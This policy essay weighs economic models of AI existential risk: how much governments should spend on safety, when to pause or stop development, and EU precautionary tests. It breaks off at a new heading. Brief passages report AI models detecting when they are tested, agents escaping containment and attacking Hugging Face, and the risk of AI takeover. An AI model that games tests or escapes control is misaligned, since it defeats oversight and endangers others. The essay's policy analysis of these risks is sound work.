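At baseline, the starting risk *δ*₀ is 1%, and the share that money could remove, *φ*, is half. The rate *a* depends on how much of the removable risk would disappear if people spent a year's GDP on safety. Jones assumes half, so over ten years *a* is −10 × ln(0.5), or 6.93. Spending a year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones wrote in slides from August 2025.

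The value of life also needs adjusting. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, which reduces 180 to 135, and discounting at about 1% a year reduces it to 122. The best share of GDP is then the value of *s* that solves

e^(6.93*s*) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − *s*)².

The 0.005 is the removable risk, which is half of the 1% starting risk. The last term reflects the assumption that giving up a dollar hurts more as people get poorer. At *s* = 0.158 both sides are about 3, so the baseline answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. With a starting risk of 0.5%, the 0.005 becomes 0.0025, and the two sides are equal at 8.3% of GDP.

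The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
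| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, equal in number to those now alive | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Greater effectiveness can lower the amount worth spending. Spending is lower at 80% effectiveness than at the baseline 50% because less money achieves more of the risk reduction.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the uncertain assumptions. The starting risk varied from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best amount was still zero in 13% of runs.

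### When the best amount is zero

Spending should be zero when even the first dollar costs more than the risk it removes. Jones approximates this condition as

effectiveness × years × removable risk × value of life < 1.

At baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.005 × 120 = 3, well above 1. If we leave the starting risk as a variable, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 120 = 300 times that risk, so spending should stop if the risk is below 1/300, or about 0.33%. The exact condition uses 6.93 instead of 0.5 × 10, and 122 instead of 120, which lowers the break-even risk to 1/(6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or about 0.24%. We calculated these two break-even figures from Jones's condition; Jones doesn't give them.

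The break-even point depends heavily on the other assumptions. By the exact condition, it rises to 0.59% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 0.73% if spending a year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk. So two people who both put the risk at 0.5% could disagree about whether to spend anything just because they disagree about how effective safety work is.

### A problem with the ten-year cost

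The model's results don't fit the simple calculation that motivates them. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person but costs each person about $85,000. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of a year's GDP and leave a third of the removable risk.

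The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. People give up consumption for ten years, and the formula for risk counts ten years of spending. But the model measures the value of life in years of consumption and compares it with only one year's sacrifice. To count all ten years, we divide the baseline value of 122 by ten, which gives 12.2. This correction is also our own. With it, every row of the table drops to zero except the last, which falls from 29.5% to about 2.7%, and the break-even risk rises tenfold, to about 2.4%.

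The corrected formula still gives large budgets if the risk is higher. At the regulator's single estimate of 4%, it gives 5.9% of GDP, or about $1.8 trillion a year in the United States. At 10% it gives 15.8%, the figure that Jones obtained for a risk of 1%. But if half of the 4% is the risk of disempowerment that people survive, the risk of death is only 2%, and the formula again gives zero. The value of a statistical life doesn't cover the loss of control over the future, so a regulator would have to add a separate value for it.

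Even at a 1% risk, some spending is justified if the first projects are at least 2.4 times as effective as Jones assumes. That is quite possible, because the assumption covers spending that runs into the trillions, and the best projects usually come first. The model alone therefore isn't enough to set a budget. Jones's practical recommendations are also well below the baseline. In the August slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, and Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year. These sums also depend on how effective the spending is.

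### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley start with a list of projects instead of a share of GDP. They ask whether the US government should fund measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates imply a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade from these three sources. On these estimates, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

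They expect their measures to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
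4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The measures therefore pass the cost-benefit test, even if every cost is paid at the start. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the case doesn't depend on counting benefits to future generations. Under less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

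The weak point is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This clarifies the claim but isn't evidence for it. Little of the spending is for AI, either. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, about $300 billion is for defence against biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

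The same method can test the AI portion alone. On the cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion over the decade is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. If the risk is 1%, that means removing about 1/650 of it. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years would have to cut the risk by about 0.15 percentage points, which is around 1/7 of a 1% risk or 1/26 of a 4% risk. A minister with modest hopes for the research can defend the smaller budget, but would need much better evidence to defend the larger one.

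### How much future generations change

Extinction would also prevent all future people from being born. Jones includes them by adding a future population as large as the present one and counting each newborn life as worth twice that of a 40-year-old. This triples the value of survival. In the simulations, average spending rises from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending falls from 33% to 15%.

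Much larger numbers are possible, since humanity could last for a very long time. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with the distant future, often argue that the loss of all those future generations would be overwhelming. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic, but think a government can't base its budget on this view, because it would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove any government that tried to impose them. The state might have to cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers large salaries to abandon risky fields, and build underground colonies whose residents never leave.

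They also argue that this extra spending would achieve fairly little, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies funding the best projects, and each project that succeeds leaves less risk for the next to reduce. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and then a 10% chance of ending civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25.

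This argument is convincing for research, where the cheapest opportunities are still open. It is less convincing if the only effective protection against AI requires a very large sacrifice, such as giving up most of the technology's benefits for many years. Whether that sacrifice is justified could depend on how much weight future generations receive. Shulman and Thornley would count future generations only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay to help them. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year for people not yet born, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on their behalf.

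### Objections to the model

The economist Lashkari raised several objections in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, but praised Jones for persisting with an important problem despite scarce data.

Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost about 4% of GDP as people stayed at home to avoid a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk, and Jones reasons that a similar danger from AI might deserve a similar effort. Lashkari replies that Covid killed identifiable people and the cost of responding to it was well defined, whereas the threat from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would pay for. Jones accepts that 4% may not have been the right amount. The pandemic therefore shows that people will make large sacrifices once they can see a danger, but it is little help in setting a budget beforehand. Lashkari also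 suggests a comparison with climate change, and puts US spending on it at 0.6–1.2% of GDP, which is a larger share than Jones's $100 billion would be.

Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. The value of a statistical life is based on small risks to separate people, so multiplying it by the whole population leaves out any further significance of losing everyone. Most people would probably say that extinction is worse, which would make the total too low. US spending on asteroid defence, however, suggests the total is too high, since Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that it implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life. Chevalier accepts that this figure may reflect poor public understanding of rare dangers rather than little concern about extinction. Low spending on asteroid defence, a neglected field,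 is therefore a weak reason to set a low budget for AI risk.

The most damaging objection is that nobody knows how effective the spending would be. Lashkari compares two of Jones's results. The best budget is about $1,000 per person if a 1% rise in spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, but about $13,800 in the full model, mainly because that model assumes spending is far more effective. Jones has no measurements to support either assumption. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* argues for at least a thousandfold increase, but one reader commented that many people who try to reduce the risk accuse one another of making it worse. If some projects do harm, a larger budget could increase the danger. That is a reason to check what each project does before expanding it, especially if it is safety research that also makes AI more capable.

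Lashkari's remaining points are about how the model frames the decision. It uses a single probability, but someone who dislikes unknown probabilities might plan for the highest credible one. For the regulator that is 10%, which would justify much more spending than 4%. The model also treats the budget as one choice made in advance, although a government can fund research this year, see whether the methods work, and then raise or cut the budget. Early research is therefore worth more than the risk it removes directly, because it improves later decisions. Finally, most proposed precautions would also affect the pace of AI development, which Jones takes as given. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner include the choice of pace and still find that very large spending is justified.

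### What funders spend now

The best current figures are for philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, lists what each major funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The entries total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and several entries are guesses. The list leaves out the AI companies' own safety teams and most government spending. One government-led programme, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, has over £27 million for some 60 research projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

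Spending on AI itself is hundreds of times larger. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts investment in the United States alone at $581 billion, or 1.8% of GDP.

| Annual amount | Multiple of safety philanthropy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI safety philanthropy, 2026: $1.85 billion | 1 |
| Jones's "straightforward" budget: $100 billion | 54 |
| 1% of US GDP: $310 billion | 168 |
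| AI investment in the United States, 2026: $581 billion | 314 |
| AI investment worldwide, 2026: $1 trillion | 541 |

More than half of the philanthropic total comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The next largest funder is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It has pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, a programme that includes model safety, but paid out only about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Manifund expects it to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, but the foundation had not published a list of the grants by November.

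AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the companies' value. A fall in their share prices could reduce funding for AI safety just when the companies were most tempted to neglect it. Public money would avoid that problem, but Chevalier reports that Congress and the president reduced spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, because research that prevents extinction protects everyone.

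### Could the field use more money?

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and training new researchers rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Finding good projects is now harder than finding money, at least for large grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by the organisation's staff, explains that many critical gaps have attracted no good applications, so staff must identify what is missing and recruit people to start it. This takes far more time per dollar than choosing among applicants. In September 2026 the organisation invited founders to propose new safety organisations, with funding that could exceed $200 million each.

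Many small projects apply for funding and don't get it. One new programme, grantmaking.ai, had $1 million to give and funded 33 of 581 applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of its own estimate. The number of applications shows that many people want to do this work, but not that the rejected projects would have made anyone safer.

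Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 75 staff for $1 billion of AI safety grants. At that ratio, distributing $100 billion a year would take 7,500 people. If total safety philanthropy doubled every year from its 2026 level, it would take nearly six years to reach $100 billion, more than half of the ten-year window. Computing power can expand faster than staff. Nvidia has committed $250 million worth of it over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, but people still have to decide which experiments to run on it.

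For now, a government should increase spending as fast as competent people can use the money, and apply the cost-benefit test to each increase. An extra $1 billion a year is easy to justify, because it needs to cut risk by only 0.0015 points over a decade. Before each further increase, officials should ask independent reviewers what the last one achieved, such as whether a new method reliably stops agents from breaking out of their test environments. If the reviewers find no results like this, the next billion would be better spent on finding out why, or on a different kind of precaution.

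## Decide whether to proceed, slow down or stop

Funding safety research does little good if companies build dangerous systems before researchers finish the work. A government can also decide whether to let companies continue, slow them down, or stop them until they meet some condition. Economists have studied this choice as a trade-off between faster growth and the risk of extinction, and their answers range from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting almost none.

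### Trading risk for growth

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), society can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate *g* but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone in each year of use. After *T* years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). The best time to switch the AI off is when

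*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and people consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, *g*/*δ* is 10. Society should then run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. After that, another year of growth is worth less than the lives it endangers.

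How long this takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Annual risk | *γ* | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
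| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | none | 0% |

At a 2% annual risk, *g*/*δ* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on. When *γ* is 1, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% therefore cuts the time society should run the AI from 40 years to zero. Jones made up both risk figures to show this sensitivity.

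When *γ* is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume, so even very rapid growth doesn't justify a large risk. Longer lives can, because extra years don't lose value as people get richer in the way that extra consumption does. Jones finds that if AI greatly reduced ordinary mortality, even people with a high *γ* could reasonably accept a large risk of extinction.

The simple model assumes no growth while the AI is off, so it overstates the loss from stopping. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, and in one case the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the risk falls to 0.9% or people care a good deal about the distant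 future. In the other cases, the harm from postponing growth outweighs the gain in safety.

### The 0.28% limit

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare a world where people never hand control to AI and growth is 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over the main decisions and either kills everyone at once or brings growth of 30% a year forever. Their baseline assumes that people discount the future at 3% a year and that *γ* is 1.5, so each doubling of consumption adds about 71% as much wellbeing as the one before. Under these assumptions, society should develop the AI only if the probability of extinction is below 0.28%.

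The regulator's range of 1% to 10% is entirely above that limit. But the limit depends on how highly people are assumed to value life relative to consumption. The published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. With *γ* at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People who value life so highly gain almost nothing from getting richer. The last column below repeats the calculation with Jones's figure of six, which Growiec and Prettner don't do.

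| *γ* | Published limit | Limit if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

With Jones's value of life, the baseline limit is above the regulator's whole range, so the 0.28% figure is too sensitive to that value to use as a rule. The calculation also compares developing the AI with never developing it. A two-year delay gives up far less growth than never developing the AI, so much weaker evidence of danger could justify a delay.

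Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to remove the risk. Even with *γ* at 1, they would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This result is less sensitive to the value placed on life, and falls only to about 80% with Jones's value. But in the model, people's consumption grows by 30% a year, so they would be back at their starting level after about seven years. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a government could raise in taxes now.

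### People who die while cures wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that AI far more capable than humans could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and that people who call for a halt tend to overlook those who would die waiting. About 170,000 people die every day. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die without such an advance.

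Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and AI would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Someone who wants to live as long as possible should accept a probability *x* of immediate extinction if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

These limits also come from a choice between now and never. Bostrom goes on to calculate the best delay if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results, for people who don't discount the future:

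| Risk if released now | Best delay if risk falls 10% a year | Best delay if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 5% | none | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

At the regulator's single estimate of 4%, this supports a delay of a few months at most.

However, the model overestimates deaths during a short delay. It assumes that everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, because the average person has 40 years left. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. With that lower death rate, the same formula favors waiting when the risk is above about 6% (instead of 19%) if research cuts it by 10% a year, or above about 1% (instead of 3.4%) if research halves it each year. At a risk of 4%, halving it each year would then justify a delay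 of about two years, but cutting it by 10% a year would still justify none. During a long delay, the death rate would rise closer to 1 in 40 as the people now alive grew older.

A minister can use a simpler version of this test. About 0.8% of humanity dies each year. If AI would eventually prevent nearly all of these deaths, a year's delay has to cut the probability of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many existing people as would die because of it. For a 4% risk, that means a cut of one fifth. If AI would prevent only half of the deaths, 0.4 points would be enough. Less dangerous AI might also deliver some of the cures, in which case fewer people would die because of a pause on the most capable general models. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from less advanced AI, or from ordinary medicine, could make much longer delays worthwhile.

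The delay harms some people more than others. Old and sick people may not live to see a cautious release, and people with hard lives have less to lose if the release fails. Jones makes a similar point about income, since growth is worth more to the poor. A government that gives priority to the worst-off therefore has a reason to move faster. But it must also consider that a failed release would kill young and healthy people who could have waited.

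Bostrom counts only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that societies shouldn't make decisions on that basis. A defender replied that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, caring little about people in other countries. Counting future generations generally favours longer delays, but only up to a point. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity that accumulate during a delay, and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole.

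### What waiting can teach

When one option is irreversible, waiting has value in itself because a government can look at new evidence before it commits. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about building on wild land. Builders can't restore what was there, so leaving the land alone for now keeps both options open. Jones cites a similar result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman for technologies such as AI, which bring both large benefits and large costs. If the costs are partly irreversible, it can be best to adopt the technology later.

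Under the illustrative scores used earlier (−1,000 for catastrophe, 100 for safe AI and 20 for a pause), proceeding now at a 4% risk of catastrophe has an expected score of 56. This is higher than the 20 for a pause, so a regulator whose only other option was a permanent pause would proceed.

Suppose the regulator can also wait two years while researchers run tests, and that the delay reduces the benefits of safe AI from 100 to 95. If the tests always reveal whether the AI is dangerous, waiting is worth 0.96 × 95 + 0.04 × 20 = 92, far more than proceeding. If the tests reveal nothing and companies go ahead anyway, waiting is worth only 51.2. If the tests never raise a false alarm, they need to detect only 12% of dangerous systems for waiting to be better than proceeding. If they detect half, waiting is worth 71.6 without false alarms, and it remains better than proceeding unless the tests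 wrongly flag more than about 22% of safe systems.

A regulator can reject a permanent ban and still have good reason for a delay, provided the delay produces information. Models often detect when they are being tested, so researchers would have to use the time to develop better tests instead of repeating existing ones.

A rule that responds to test results also works better than a fixed date. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes simulations in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the risk at release from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, systems that keep passing don't have to wait as long as the worst case would require, so the tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, though the risk is slightly higher.

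A pause can be irreversible too. Officials may never lift it, or the public may come to regard advanced AI as unthinkable. In the example above, waiting isn't worthwhile if the pause has more than a 50% chance of becoming permanent, even with perfect tests. With tests that catch half of the dangerous systems, the limit is about 30%. Supporters of a pause should therefore specify in advance what evidence would justify ending it.

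### Rivals and enforcers

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. It could come so early that it achieves nothing and discredits later warnings. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, which get less outside scrutiny. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies couldn't train new models, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ended.

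The most serious of these objections is that a halt might let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose a careful company's next system carries a 4% risk, and a two-year pause would lower this to 2%. A careless rival would build a system with an 8% risk if it overtook the company during the pause. If the chance of being overtaken is *s*, the risk after pausing is 2% + 6% × *s*, which is below 4% only if *s* is less than a third. A company that expects to lose its lead would therefore make the world more dangerous by pausing. But any company can make this argument about its rivals, so a board that relies on it should have evidence that the rival is less careful and would take the lead.

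Enforcing a halt could also concentrate power dangerously. An authority that could stop AI development everywhere would need the power to inspect sites in every country with large data centres. If better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model on small computers, inspectors would have to watch many more people. Bostrom warns that such a regime could drift towards global totalitarianism. A permanent dictatorship would deprive most people of control over the future, much as an AI takeover would, so a minister can't treat this risk as a minor side effect. However, letting the race continue also concentrates power in the company or state that wins. A halt that covers only the largest training runs and lapses unless governments renew it gives enforcers much less power than a general ban.

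Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment, because he expects researchers to learn most when they can study the actual system. This is plausible, and a brief pause has less time to go wrong. But developers would have to contain the system while they study it. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain agents during a test, and they attacked Hugging Face. If a system can escape while it is being studied, a pause at that stage comes too late. Companies that race to reach the capability also get there with less safety knowledge and little lead over competitors to use for a pause.

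### Three companies in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much competition could speed up that approach. The model covers the same rapid advance as Gan's earlier scenario, up to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Each also devotes 5% to safety research, and slower progress gives that research more time. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and the first company to reach that level of AI has the best chance of winning a large commercial prize.

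Gan works out how much safety a month of delay has to buy before a company will accept it. Safety here means a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe. If all three slow down together, nobody loses ground, and the only cost is a month's discounting, *r* = 0.25%. A company that decides alone requires

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

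*N* is the number of companies, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term is three times *r* because each company counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the second term comes from the contest for the prize. A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety for each month of delay as the three companies would if they decided together.

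| Who slows down | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 months | 75% |
| One company, to the pace of the common rule | not given | 57% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, without that limit | 69 months | 5.8% |

When one company slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The company's restraint reduces risk by 27% as much as a rule binding all three companies would. More safety research doesn't replace a limit on speed either. If every company raised the share it spends on safety research from 5% to 25%, they would race harder, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Adding a common rule would lower it to 4.1%.

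The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's scenario and are not estimates. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce the assumed speed of the race, so the result isn't evidence that competition is that strong. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%, and the period would last about 48 months by Gan's formula. The extra 30 months would lead to at most about 155 million deaths, or 2% of humanity, while the risk would fall by 21 percentage points, so this slowdown easily passes the test based on Bostrom's death figures.

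If the starting risk is below about 11.8%, the companies don't race at the assumed speed, however strong the contest. The regulator's range is below that level, but it also covers the possibility that the decade passes without this rapid advance in AI, whereas Gan's probabilities apply only if the advance happens. For example, a 40% chance of the advance and a 25% risk during it would together give 10%.

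The model leaves out foreign rivals and assumes that safety research keeps producing useful knowledge. Without that knowledge, slower development would only lengthen people's exposure to dangerous systems, so a racing company would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. In Bostrom's model, too, if safety research makes no progress, the best choice at most levels of risk is not to delay.

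### When each choice is the precautionary one

The regulator's best estimate of the risk is 4%, far above the 0.1% tolerability limit set earlier. Above that limit, more capable models are allowed only if every alternative is at least as dangerous. The harm from delay helps determine what kind of restraint to impose and for how long, but it doesn't justify carrying on as before. Someone who rejects the limit has to compare how much a delay would reduce the risk with the lives and growth that would be lost.

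Proceeding is the precautionary choice if stopping would leave the danger just as high. This could happen if a less careful rival took the lead or if nobody learned anything during the delay. Proceeding could also become the right choice if better evidence brought the risk estimate below 0.1%. The developer should have to support any of these claims with evidence that outsiders can check. A company that continues because of its rivals also has no excuse for neglecting safety, since its argument depends on being more careful than they are.

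Slowing down makes most sense when developers can still control their systems, the main rivals face the same limit, and each period of delay produces better safeguards or tests. It suits a regulator whose estimate of the risk runs from 1% to 10%, because it lets the regulator proceed or stop later. At each review, the regulator should ask whether the past year cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. If it didn't, officials should change how they are using the delay before they extend it. A single company can slow down before any common rule exists by using its lead to work on safety, but Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months.

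Stopping is justified when a developer can't show that it could regain control of its models, because further training would add to the danger and even testing could be unsafe. If only one developer fails to show this, the regulator can stop that company alone. The lead then passes to competitors that have passed the same test, which largely answers the objection that stopping would hand the lead to careless rivals in the same country. If no developer can pass, or if the careless rival is abroad, a national halt may last only as long as the country's lead, and a longer one needs an agreement that other governments can verify. Such a halt should exempt medical AI that doesn't require more capable general models, and it should end when developers can demonstrate control.

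## Choose measures in proportion to the threat

A regulator who decides on restraint still has to pick a measure. The laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from requiring a published safety policy to halting AI development worldwide. Since 2000, the European Union has had general tests for choosing among precautions, and these tests are a useful starting point for AI.

### The European Commission's five tests

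The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) lists five tests for a precaution, and a measure against AI catastrophe could fail any of them. The measure should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, apply without discrimination, and be consistent with similar measures. Officials should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's summary, adds that all interested parties should take part in studying the options once the scientific results are available.

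People usually invoke proportionality against strict measures. The Commission warns that a total ban isn't always proportionate, but accepts that it is sometimes the only possible response. Measures can also be disproportionate because they are too weak. If a government adopts the 0.1% tolerability limit and its best estimate of the ten-year risk is 4%, its precautions together have to cut the risk fortyfold, which no reporting rule could do alone. Officials can't judge whether measures are proportionate until someone chooses a level of protection, and no government has chosen one for AI catastrophe.

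Non-discrimination means treating comparable situations alike and different ones differently, unless there are objective grounds for doing otherwise. A law that covers only companies above a certain revenue misses a small company with an equally dangerous model, and one that covers only public releases misses models that developers use only internally. The European Commission also wanted its guidelines to prevent precaution from becoming disguised protectionism. AI rules that only the richest companies could afford to follow would similarly protect those companies from competitors.

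To check consistency, the Commission compares a precaution with measures in equivalent areas where the science is complete. The result depends on which area counts as equivalent. A compulsory audit looks strict compared with the rules for most other software, but lax compared with those for reactors and airliners, which need official approval before they can operate. Because the harm at issue is mass death, reactors and airliners are the better comparison.

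The examination of costs and benefits is meant to cover more than economics, including how well a measure works and whether the public accepts it. An official could get it wrong by counting companies' lost revenue but not the patients who wait longer for a cure, or by assuming that foreign rivals will make no progress.

Under the review test, a measure stays in force as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society. But if models can detect when they are being tested, the data may stay inconclusive for years, so a temporary measure could last indefinitely. A law can also go out of date between reviews if it relies on a technical measure that developers find ways to get around.

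### Research and monitoring

The lightest measures gather information without restricting anyone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways the company checks whether its models behave as intended. Researchers run fixed tasks designed to provoke known faults, such as attacking systems outside the assignment. They also monitor for misbehaviour during training and in real use, and use AI agents to search for ways to make a model misbehave. Warning signs during training help the company decide whether to continue a run, so monitoring can also reduce the danger directly.

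In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers, who might have expected models to behave better under observation. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. But newer models may detect that a test is artificial when older ones didn't, so researchers have to keep rebuilding the tests. Monitoring also doesn't oblige a company to act on the results, however accurate they are.

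Safety and security work mainly requires skilled people's time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to it from improving its models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has also dealt with over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. This work would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival, because it also protects against ordinary thieves.

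In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommend that the United States start with "low-regret" measures, which would have minimal downsides if the risks proved overblown. Research and monitoring easily meet this standard. Fist and Khan think slowing AI could have large downsides for society, but they want the government to prepare now in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

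### Published frameworks and incident reports

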